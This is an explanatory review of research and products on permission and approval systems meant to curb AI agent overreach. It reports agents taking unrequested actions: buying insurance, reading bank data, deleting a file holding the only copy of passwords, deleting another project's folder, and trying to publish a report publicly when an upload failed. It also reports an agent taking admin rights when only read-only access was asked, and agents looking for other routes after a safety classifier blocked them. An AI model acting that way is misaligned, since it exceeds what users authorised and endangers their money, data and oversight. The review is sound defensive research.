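A trial run can show what a command did, but someone still has to decide whether they want the result. Many everyday actions, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", are clear without a trial run, and people only have to decide whether to allow them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people control such actions better if they set rules in advance.

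The rules covered four categories of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each category, the user chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it. One rule about spending could cover a taxi app, an airline and a shop, and the user wouldn't need to know anything about the tools the agent used.

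### A simulated day with an assistant

In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults through a paid testing service, excluded people who worked in software, and analysed the decisions of 113 participants. All supervised the same scripted assistant as it organised an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and finished the trip plans. The assistant had no access to real accounts or money.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding travel insurance that nobody had requested.

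One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a language model reviewed the actions first. It let eight run and sent ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically for this group.

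Every group saw the same one-line descriptions, which included the relevant data, recipient or amount. When an action needed a decision, "Allow" and "Deny" buttons appeared with it. The tool's technical name was available behind an icon. Yan did not label any action as requested or unrequested.

### More overreach got through with rules

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User's own rules |
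|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than in the automated review group (3.2 to 25.8). The rules group therefore let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person than the group that approved each action, and about 1.0 more than the automated review group. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved each action remained statistically significant.

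The assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial recruitment to bring it closer in size to the others. But the gaps were at least as large among the 94 people from the initial random assignment, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5). Only 16 of those people had set rules, so the intervals are wide.

The model that reviewed actions in this study could only allow an action or pass it to the person, so people made all 166 denials behind the 53.9% figure. That figure is therefore weak evidence about a system like Anthropic's auto mode, which can block actions itself. If Yan's model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride.

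The rules group was worse at blocking, without a clear gain elsewhere. People who approved each action let 94.1% of the necessary actions run, compared with 96.9% under automated review. In the initial random sample, the rules group's completion rate was 3.8 points higher than that of the group approving each action (0.0 to 7.6) and 0.7 points higher than that of the automated review group (−1.9 to 3.4). Yan doesn't claim that the three designs were equally good at completing tasks, because the study plan hadn't set a margin for judging that.

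Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but the saving in total time was uncertain. The estimated saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Judging from Yan's figures, people spent about 31 seconds setting their rules. Reusing those rules on a second, similar day would save them roughly 45 seconds compared with approving everything, so the time savings could become worthwhile with longer use.

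### Most rules put off the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

The assistant proposed 245 overreach actions across the group. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to a person for approval. People approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

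It is understandable that people chose "ask", since a "never" rule on spending would have stopped the airport ride and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. The "never" rules people did set blocked 11 necessary actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A rule about a whole category covers only what the agent may do. Narrower rules, such as permission to message one particular person, might settle more decisions in advance.

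Private data was different because every private-data action in the simulation was overreach. Participants couldn't know that the day would include no legitimate need for private data, and someone who expects an assistant to book flights might reasonably want it to ask for their passport number. For this category, 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". The assistant read bank transactions or private messages in 36 of 70 cases. If everyone had chosen "never" and nothing else had changed, the share of overreach that ran in the rules group would have fallen from 60% to 46%, about the same as with automated review.

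Yan suggests showing people a preview of the rule itself. Before someone chooses "ask", the software could show examples of actions that would trigger prompts and estimate how often the prompts would appear. This might help people see that "ask" doesn't set a limit on the agent, though Yan didn't test the idea.

A real product would also have to sort actions into categories correctly. Yan fixed the categories by hand for the simulated day and tested an automatic method separately. A language model read the names and descriptions of 120 tools and labelled their possible consequences. All its labels matched the human ones for 69% of the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine its instructions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the method missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

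The method also gives each tool a single label that covers all its uses. A tool that runs shell commands can list the files in a folder or erase them, and both uses get the same label. A standing rule based on these labels therefore treats both uses the same way, and a preview that names only the category would describe them the same way.

### Clear descriptions didn't prevent approval

The prompts did more than name a category. The table shows their wording for each of the seven overreach actions and the share of people who approved it. For the rules group, the figures include only people whose rule was "ask".

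| Wording | Approval of each action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm your flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance to your trip | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read your recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that you're going traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
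| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read your private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People who judged every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach, so they weren't simply approving everything. They averaged about eight seconds per action, and people in the rules group spent about nine seconds per prompt, which is enough time to read a line about a lounge pass. Many people probably understood the unrequested actions and approved them anyway, perhaps because the actions looked useful.

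All three groups saw the same wording, so the study can't show how much the descriptions helped. People might have approved even more overreach if the prompts had read "Spend money?" or "Access private information?"

The descriptions also gave much less detail than full consequence previews would. "Read your private messages" doesn't identify the conversations or where their contents might go. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" makes clear that the deletion is final, but not whether another copy exists or whether the payroll office still needs it. The results show that a short, truthful description of an action often isn't enough to make people refuse it, but not how people would respond to more detail about its effects.

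The prompts also lacked a reminder that the user hadn't asked for the action. Before the simulated day, participants had answered general questions about what an assistant should do on its own. One question described an optional purchase "you didn't ask for", and the other questions about overreach used similar words. The rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched a question the same person had answered with "never". People approved 24 of the 56, or 43%. Yan's counts imply that they approved about 70% of the other matched actions, so the earlier answers only partly predicted their decisions.

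Some people may have changed their minds once they saw the price or the context, and others may have forgotten that the action was outside the task. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by adding "You did not ask for this" to half of the prompts. Hossain and colleagues put the user's original limit on the ledger screen for a similar reason, but they didn't test its effect separately either.

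### Why people with rules approved more

The difference in how much overreach the agents carried out is the study's best-supported result. Yan's explanation, that people with rules were more willing to approve overreach when asked, comes from an exploratory analysis. The rules group approved overreach at a rate 26.4 points higher than people who were asked to approve every action (14.7 to 38.1) and 20.6 points higher than people with automated review (9.8 to 31.5).

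These two gaps arise partly because some people never saw the prompts. People with a "never" rule on private data weren't asked to approve requests to read their messages. They would probably have refused, so their absence raises the approval rate among those who were asked. This can't explain the main result, because the 39.6% blocking rate already counts every automatic block in the rules group's favour.

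Fatigue is not a convincing explanation either, since people with rules answered fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action. People with rules may have felt that the rules already protected them and treated the remaining prompts as formalities. The instructions may also have mattered, because Yan told the automated review group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which may have put them on guard. But people asked to approve every action had no such cue, and they approved even less overreach.

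The groups differed in when they made decisions, what they had been told, how many prompts they saw and how many of those prompts concerned overreach. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. To isolate that effect, researchers could give everyone the same "ask" rules, let only half believe they had chosen the rules, and then show everyone the same prompts.

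Participants didn't seem to notice the difference in protection. They reported feeling highly in control with all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. A company that judged its permission system by how much control users felt they had could easily miss the weaker blocking.

### Whether approving overreach is a mistake

Yan counted an unrequested action as overreach whether or not the participant minded it. The call to the airport, probably a small convenience, counted as overreach, yet 98 of the 109 people asked about it approved. Without that call, approval rates for overreach were 32% for people who approved each action, 40% with automated review and 61% with rules, so the pattern doesn't depend on it. These rates don't measure unsafe approval, as those of Hossain and colleagues do. Their harmful proposals broke a limit the user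 had set, whereas the actions in Yan's study were only unrequested, and a person who approves one is giving permission at that moment.

At the end of the session, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Those answers would be the most direct evidence of whether people regretted their approvals. Yan doesn't report them, so the study can't show how many of the 133 approvals were mistakes, even by the participants' own standards. The answers would still need careful reading, because people may defend a choice they made a few minutes earlier, and nobody had lost money or data. Comparing them with the answers about the 15 actions that ran without a prompt would give some idea of how much people were defending their choices.

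Other research suggests that people often accept actions they didn't request. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, asked three computer science students whether an agent should act, ask or refuse in short scenarios. Some scenarios came in pairs with the same proposed action but different instructions. For example, an agent might move a meeting after the user had asked it to, or after the user had only asked it to look for calendar conflicts. The share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% when the user had requested the action to 52.8% when they had not. In 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, most of the students still thought the agent should act.

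The ten language models that Pochampally tested were much stricter. They chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the action was unrequested. The contrast suggests that an automated check could block many unrequested actions that people would welcome, though three students and a few kinds of scenario can't represent users in general. In Yan's study, a model that stopped every unrequested action would have prevented the airport call.

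People may also care about being asked even when they would say yes. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student first. All 20 students objected to this, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email and still wanted a chance to check it. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorisation. An approval prompt can prevent that regret even if it rarely changes what the agent does.

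Complaints on Reddit show a similar pattern. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 descriptions of agents handling delegated work badly. Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of them and took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%, while only 1.2% were about agents that asked unnecessarily. These are shares of complaints and don't show how often each problem occurs. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the problems these users had encountered most often differed from those described most often on Reddit.

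Some overreach is plainly harmful, even if it looks useful at first. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) informally asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and a file called `.env.old`. Three of the agents deleted `.env.old`, which held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Across 500 such scenarios, OpenHands, which stops to ask whether it should continue, took unrequested actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model behind it. The other three agents did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs.

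That kind of test counts asking as a success, because the agent hasn't yet done anything. In practice, the outcome then depends on the person's answer. Many people might approve "Delete .env.old", because it is accurate and sounds like part of a clean-up. To recognise the mistake, they would need to see that the file contained passwords and that no other copy existed.

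## ConLeash: offering narrower permissions in place of "always allow"

In Yan's study, people set standing rules by type of consequence, and most of these rules were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. A system could also create rules from a person's answer to a prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that does this. It offers lasting permissions narrower than the usual "Always allow", such as permission to search one folder.

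### One button for very different actions

"Always allow" usually covers a whole tool. Someone who clicks it so that a file-reading tool can open source code also lets it open a list of passwords. Claude Code users can limit such a rule to one project, but for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, this only controls when the rule is active. According to Li and colleagues, a search tool with permission to run in a sales project can still search the user's entire home folder.

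Many people don't realise how far these permissions extend. Li and colleagues presented 16 people with four situations in which "Always allow" led to an action the user hadn't intended. Most said they hadn't expected it, and their median concern was 5 out of 5.

There is also some demand for narrower permissions. In a survey of 107 software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant a request with clearly bounded scope, and 22.4% said they refused blanket permissions and preferred to answer each time.

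### Four parts and a containment test

ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools. It describes every tool call by a boundary, written φ, with four parts:

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩

- **Input scope (lᵢ)** is where the data comes from, such as one exact file, its parent folder or anywhere on the computer.
- **Output destination (lₒ)** is where the result goes, such as the agent's working context, a local file or the public internet.
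- **Data sensitivity (τ)** is either "untainted", for ordinary data, or "tainted", for sensitive data.
- **Effects (E)** are what the call does, such as read, write, delete or run code.

A lasting permission, φ′, has the same four parts. A new call falls within it if:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than", and ∧ means "and". The permission covers a call only if the call's data source and destination are no broader than the permission allows, its data is no more sensitive, and it has no additional effects.

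In Li and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reply to a product inquiry, and the agent tries to search `/project/sales/` for prices. The user allows searches in that folder from then on. ConLeash records this as permission to read ordinary data from the folder into the agent's context, and checks later calls against that permission. The home folder search comes from the paper, and the other results follow from the same check.

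| Later call | Comparison with the permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search `/project/sales/` again | All four parts fit | Runs without a prompt |
| Search `/home/` | Input scope is broader | New prompt |
| Read a password file in `/project/sales/` | Data is more sensitive | New prompt |
| Delete an old price list in `/project/sales/` | Deleting isn't a permitted effect | New prompt |

The categories are too coarse to tell some folders apart. A call that reads `/project/secrets/` may get the same four labels as one that reads `/project/src/`, so ConLeash can add a pattern that limits a permission to particular files or folders.

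The ordering of the categories also reflects a judgement about risk. ConLeash treats the internal network as narrower than the public internet, so a general permission to send data to the internet also covers a company's internal servers. For some companies, changing an internal server by mistake would do more damage than contacting an outside website.

A language model assigns the labels, and a program compares them using fixed logical rules, so the same labels always produce the same decision. A wrong label can still produce a wrong decision. Labelling is also slow, taking 4.69 seconds per call. The 8.2 milliseconds reported in the paper's abstract covers only the comparison. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing labels in advance would remove most of the labelling delay.

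### From a click to a reusable rule

When no rule settles whether a call can run, ConLeash builds a few options by starting with the exact call and widening it. If the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the lasting permissions might cover that file, everything in `/project/src/lib/`, or everything under `/project/src/`. Choosing a wider folder doesn't widen the other parts of the permission, so it still only allows reading.

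For an email with an attachment, the options limit both the files the agent may attach and the people it may send them to. A prompt might read (the wording is invented):

> Email brochure.pdf to dana@client.example
> Allow once / Deny
> Always allow this file to this address
> Always allow files from /project/sales/ to this address

ConLeash saves the chosen option as a rule and applies it to later calls. If several rules cover a call, ConLeash applies the most specific one. If the closest rules conflict and none is more specific than the others, it asks the user.

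Li and colleagues considered having the software generalise permissions automatically. If someone had permanently allowed an agent to read `main.py` and `utils.py`, the software could replace the two rules with one for the whole folder. That would reduce prompts but also give the agent access to files the user had never considered. ConLeash instead offers the wider rule as an option and lets the user choose. The user can still choose too wide a rule, but the screen shows how wide it is.

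### Rules that no approval can override

Users can also set absolute limits in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A language model translates the sentence into a formal rule and, when prompted separately, writes test cases for it. If the rule fails any test, the model tries again.

ConLeash blocks any call that breaks such a rule, without asking the user and regardless of what the user has allowed before. In the product inquiry example, the agent later finds a sensitive file in the home folder, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash tracks the file's sensitivity through the compression, so it blocks the email even if the user has given the agent lasting permission to send attachments. On the Cumulative Consent Ledger's screen, by contrast, a person could still approve an action after seeing that it broke their own limit.

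These limits depend on accurate translation into ConLeash's rule language, which can't express "allow for today" or distinguish colleagues from outsiders in a rule about whom the agent may invite to a meeting. If a translated rule misses a case, an earlier lasting permission may let the call through.

### What the benchmark measured

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 scripted sequences of tool calls. A language model wrote the sequences for 13 real tool servers, including Slack and Gmail, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash automatically allowed 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that needed a prompt or a block. It flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier permission and blocked 341 of the 356 that broke an absolute limit.

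The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore shows that ConLeash, including the model that assigns labels, nearly always makes the decisions its designers intended. It can't show whether people would want those decisions. For example, if an agent with permission to write in a folder overwrote the only copy of an important file there, the benchmark would count allowing the overwrite as correct.

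Small error rates also add up over a long task. In traces that used several servers, ConLeash handled 95.7% of individual calls correctly but got every call right in only 82.6% of the traces.

In a separate test on 50 recorded work sessions from six developers, Li and colleagues labelled 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as going beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of these. Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6, and "Always allow" stopped none.

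The comparison reflects less badly on auto mode than it seems to, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous in itself and has no record of what the user has allowed. In one session, an agent working in the folder for project A deleted a folder belonging to project B. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary local file operation, but ConLeash detected that the user's permission covered only project A.

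The test shows that ConLeash detected when an agent went beyond its existing permissions, but it can't show whether the interruptions were justified, because a user may still want an action that earlier permissions don't cover. The 278 detections amount to between five and six per session. Li and colleagues don't report how many of those actions were harmful or unwanted, or how many prompts in these sessions were unnecessary.

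### Sixteen people and two sets of buttons

Li and colleagues recruited 16 people for the user study through university department mailing lists and LinkedIn. The study was within-subject: each person completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with a conventional prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The researchers varied which tasks went with which interface and which interface came first.

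These six tasks replayed recorded tool calls. Two were harmless throughout. In the other four, the agent started with the requested work and then went beyond it. In the coding task, for example, it fixed a bug and wrote a test, then read a secret key and changed a settings file in the user's home folder. In the email task, it sent a project update to the right company and then sent confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

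With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Of the 16 participants, 15 chose lasting permissions more often with ConLeash. These permissions also reduced the number of prompts, as ConLeash automatically allowed 41.9% of the tool calls.

Participants then rated both interfaces from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better.

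| Statement | Conventional prompt, median | ConLeash, median |
|---|---|---|
| I understood what I was authorising | 4 | 5 |
| The prompts weren't too disruptive | 3 | 4 |
| I could decide quickly | 3 | 4 |
| Later actions stayed within what I intended | 3 | 5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. When the researchers described a case in which auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask, all 16 said they would trust ConLeash. But one of the researchers was on the video call throughout each session, which may have made participants kinder about the new design.

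Each person also wrote absolute limits for three further tasks with a live agent, such as a limit to stop the agent from reading a tax document. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The three failures involved vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos". The conventional interface has no equivalent feature, so it was not tested on these tasks.

The 3.5-fold difference is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions, but its size depends partly on how many lasting permissions each prompt offers. Someone clicking at random would choose a lasting permission a third of the time if the choices were "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", but 60% of the time if three lasting permissions of different scopes replaced "Always Allow".

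Counting decisions instead of people can also distort the comparison, as it did with browser warnings. With the conventional prompt, someone who clicks "Always Allow" for a tool adds one decision and sees no more prompts for it, while someone who keeps clicking "Allow" adds a decision every time. ConLeash prompts again whenever an action goes beyond the existing permission, so people have more chances to choose another lasting option. It would be useful to check what share of people gave at least one lasting permission with each interface.

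### A narrower permission can leave the current action unchanged

Li and colleagues argue that using lasting permissions more often improved security, because every permission given through ConLeash had a limit, and any action beyond it triggered another prompt. This holds for future actions if people refuse the harmful ones when prompted. The paper doesn't report how many they refused, although the researchers logged every decision and four of the tasks included actions that went too far. The study therefore can't show whether ConLeash lowered the unsafe approval rate.

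The benefit could be small. ConLeash detected 95.5% of boundary crossings in the recorded sessions. If it detected harmful escalations at the same rate and people refused only 13.6% of those it detected, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about 13% would be stopped. At the 45% refusal rate that Hossain and colleagues found for plain prompts, about 43% would be stopped. These rates come from different actions and different people, so the results aren't forecasts, but they show how much the benefit depends on what people do at the second prompt. If people approve the action and choose another lasting permission, the agent will have more authority than it had before the prompt.

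The narrower option does even less about the action already on the screen. If the brochure in the email prompt contains confidential prices, "Always allow this file to this address" sends them just as "Allow once" would, and also lets the agent send them again. Of the four options, only "Deny" prevents the leak. A study that counted the narrower option as safe because it permits less than "Always allow" would misclassify a choice that leaks the prices.

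Location sharing on phones works differently, because choosing the narrower option immediately reduces what the app receives. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed location requests from three imaginary apps to 2,579 Android users in the US. Each request offered approximate and precise location side by side, with neither preselected.

| App | Refused access | Chose approximate location, among those who allowed access |
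|---|---|---|
| Local news | 16.9% | 71.3% |
| Ride sharing | 2.4% | 9.3% |

People mostly chose approximate location when it was enough for the app to work well, and precise location when a driver would need to find them. This is stronger evidence than the ConLeash study provides that people can fit the scope of a permission to a task, although their choices were hypothetical. They were also choosing between two familiar ideas, whereas judging whether an agent needs `/project/src/lib/` or all of `/project/src/` requires knowing how the project is organised.

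People could choose to share only their approximate location, but 57.1% still gave some access to the third app in the experiment, a wallpaper app with no real need for location. The explanations in the requests had no detectable effect on any of these choices, and only 32% of people could identify the last explanation they had seen. Every request included the approximate option, so the experiment can't show whether offering it made people less likely to share their precise location or less likely to refuse.

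### Whether people delegate more

A limited permission is easier to agree to than an unlimited one, so offering it could increase the total authority people give an agent. In the ConLeash study, lasting permissions rose by 33 percentage points. Even if everyone who would have chosen "Always Allow" chose a narrower permission instead, most of the lasting permissions given through ConLeash would have replaced one-time answers.

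The effect on safety depends on which choice the new option replaces. It leaves people with more control than "Always Allow" would, but less than if they had checked each request, because the agent can now take similar actions without review. Li and colleagues reply that people who keep clicking "Allow once" aren't necessarily safer, since only 3 of the 16 participants said they usually read prompts carefully. That is a fair point about inattentive users, but it doesn't apply to people who do read the prompts.

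Research on privacy gives another reason for concern. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 134 people ten questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Other groups gave permission by ticking either a single box, shown before the questions, that covered all their answers, or a separate box next to each question.

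People with explicit control released more information for publication, and those with a box for each question released the most. Everyone given a single box ticked it. One of the single-box groups could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth, and all of them agreed, although this made them much easier to identify. Brandimarte and colleagues argue that control over releasing information reassured people and distracted them from what others might do with it afterwards.

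Answering survey questions is very different from giving an agent access to files, so this doesn't establish that scoped permissions have the same effect. But the ConLeash ratings fit the pattern. People's confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended rose from 3 to 5, the largest change among the four ratings. Some of that confidence was justified, since ConLeash limits what a permission covers. It would be misplaced if people also worried less about mistakes within those limits, such as an agent with permission to edit a project overwriting the wrong file there. An experiment could test this by including harmful actions both inside and outside the permissions people had given and counting how many ran with each interface.

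The lasting permissions also accumulate. ConLeash has no way to make one expire at the end of the day, so users have to revoke any they no longer want an agent to have. Only six of the 21 proposals for agent permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

Narrow permissions can also be harder to withdraw than broad ones, because several may overlap. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access control system in which users can grant access to part of their data, such as one month of a calendar. If a user grants access to October and later adds another permission that includes October, both can remain in force. Deleting one may then not stop the agent from reading October's appointments, and users of *AC4A* have to notice this themselves.

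## Approval screens with more than two answers

ConLeash lets people narrow an agent's future permissions, but the action on the screen still runs as the agent proposed it. Other products let people edit the action, refuse it with instructions, revise the plan behind it, or approve only part of a batch. These products differ in who writes the alternative and whether anything checks it again before it runs.

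### Editing or refusing a database command

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, documentation for a framework for building agents, uses the example request "Archive old orders, then delete them." The agent makes two tool calls that need approval. One writes `orders_archive.csv`, and the other deletes every order from before 2025.

The developer in this example lets the reviewer edit the first call, so the reviewer could send the file to an archive folder instead. The software checks the edited call against the list of inputs the tool accepts. This check would catch an edit that left out the file's contents, but not one that put customer records in a folder the whole company can read. After the edited call runs, the model receives the result with a note that a person replaced its call and that it should not repeat the original. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because after a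 large change the model may run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

The reviewer can only approve or reject the deletion. In the example, they approve the archive and reject the deletion with the message "Archive the rows before deleting them." The agent has to propose the deletion again later, which gives the reviewer a new prompt.

The archive and deletion requests can appear in either order, and each call runs once its request is answered, so a reviewer who approves the deletion first could lose the orders before they are archived. The archive in the example also contains only one order, while the sample deletion tool reports deleting 42 rows. These are placeholder values, but a real archive could also be incomplete, and a reviewer couldn't tell from its file name.

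Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, documentation for another developer toolkit, describes only approval or denial, with an optional reason. Before running an approved call, the toolkit checks the input again and reapplies the developer's rules. Developers can also add a digital signature that ties the approval to the exact tool and arguments, so any later change invalidates the approval. To get a narrower action, the person has to deny the call and wait for the agent to propose another. This is slower than editing, but the person sees the exact call that will run.

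### Approving part of a batch

Glean sells AI agents that work across a company's apps. In an example from Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, an agent drafts a status update in a Google document and then posts a link to it in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. The agent pauses for approval before each step. When the user clicks "Allow" for the Jira comment, they see a preview where they can edit the comment before it is posted. When they click "Allow" for the Google document, the agent creates it immediately, because Glean has no such preview for Google and Microsoft tools that create documents, emails or spreadsheets. A user who has learned to expect a preview after clicking "Allow" could approve a document they meant to edit first.

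When one request produces many actions, such as a set of Slack messages, Glean shows a card for each with its recipient and full text. The user can approve or skip each one, and only the approved actions run. If one of ten client emails has the wrong price, the user can skip it and still send the other nine.

Partial approval suits actions that don't depend on each other. If a batch creates a document and emails a link to it, approving only the email would send a link to a document that doesn't exist. Flowsh's all-or-nothing review of file changes avoids this.

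### Revising a plan

People can also change an agent's course before it proposes any action. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that writes a plan in ordinary sentences and waits for the user to accept it. If someone asks for a Surface laptop charger, the plan might be to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change that step. The agent then updates the plan, and the user reviews it again. If the agent needs a new plan partway through, it has to ask for approval again.

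After accepting the plan, the user may still have to approve some steps. Magentic-UI always asks for approval before actions its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. Only some button clicks are irreversible, so a second model decides whether the user needs to approve the click that buys the charger. If so, the user can only approve or refuse.

In Claude Code, the user can approve a plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The approval option they choose also determines who reviews later actions. If the session started with the option to skip permission checks, one answer approves the plan and turns off further prompts, according to Anthropic. Claude Code also adds "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to many of its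 prompts for shell commands. These extra answers change how much the user will review later, but don't make the current action safer.

xAI's coding agent lets users comment on particular lines of a plan. But according to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the mode blocks only the file-editing tools before approval, so a shell command can still write to files.

| Product | Alternative | Who writes it | Check before it runs |
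|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Edited arguments | The person | Whether the tool accepts the inputs |
| LangChain | Refusal with instructions | The agent, following the person's message | A new prompt, if the tool needs approval |
| Glean | Edited text, or selected items from a batch | The person | No further check documented |
| Magentic-UI | Revised plan | The person and the agent | The person accepts the new plan, and some steps need separate approval |

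None of these products uses fixed software to write the alternative. ConLeash, built by Li and colleagues, comes closer. It generates permission options by widening the proposed call in set steps. That works for folders and recipients, but widening a web address can't find a better shop for a charger.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but it doesn't show that plans are better for catching harmful actions.

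A plan to rewrite a login page involves many choices a user might dislike, while a command to run the tests involves almost none. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better draft. If users eventually accepted every plan, a 39% rejection rate would amount to about two revisions for every three accepted plans.

Frequency also matters. Someone might read one plan at the start of a task and then answer dozens of prompts while trying to finish it. Plans would probably get less attention if they appeared as often as the prompts do.

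Changing a plan before work starts causes little disruption, while refusing a command halfway through can stall the job. But a mistake in the plan can affect everything that follows, so users have more reason to read it closely.

A fair test would show some people a harmful step within a plan and others the same step in a single prompt, then compare how many in each group stopped it. Some harm would be invisible in both formats. For example, neither "rebuild the project" in a plan nor `make clean && make` in a prompt shows whether the build will delete the source code.

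### When Claude looks for another route

In auto mode, the agent usually looks for the alternative itself. When the automated check blocks an action, Claude receives a message and tries something else. In most sessions the message is just "Blocked by classifier". The evidence from LEANGUARD and MetaPermit suggests that a fuller message might help the agent finish more tasks. Claude's next attempt goes through the same check unless it is a kind of action that runs without one, such as most file edits in the working folder. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a similar loop, in which a blocked agent gets feedback and proposes a revised action from the same point.

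After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one by hand. Otherwise, Claude may choose an alternative without the user comparing it with the blocked action.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.
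- Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Anthropic writes that in each case Claude found a safer path or checked with the user first. It doesn't describe the safer paths, so readers can't judge whether those paths completed the task. Anthropic also chose these cases as examples of success, so they don't show how often a blocked agent finds a good alternative.

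The first incident shows that an alternative isn't always safer. When the upload failed, Claude's alternative was to publish the report, which was far more dangerous. If the agent had offered the option "Share it through a public link instead", a hurried user might have seen it as a helpful way around a technical fault.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that auto mode blocked Claude in about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto. One Gusto engineer said that Claude had been drifting from his request when auto mode stopped it. The 10% figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct or what Claude did afterwards. Some users still want to decide certain things themselves. An engineer at Nuro reviews each action by hand when Claude comments on a colleague's code for him, and a manager at Garner Health set auto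 mode not to approve messages to other people.

### Several simulated futures side by side

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing people several possible futures before they commit to one. Agents can already explore many possible actions while planning, but the user usually sees only the one the agent selects. Under this proposal, the agent would also show some of the others, each with its likely risks and drawbacks, combining a consequence preview with a set of alternatives.

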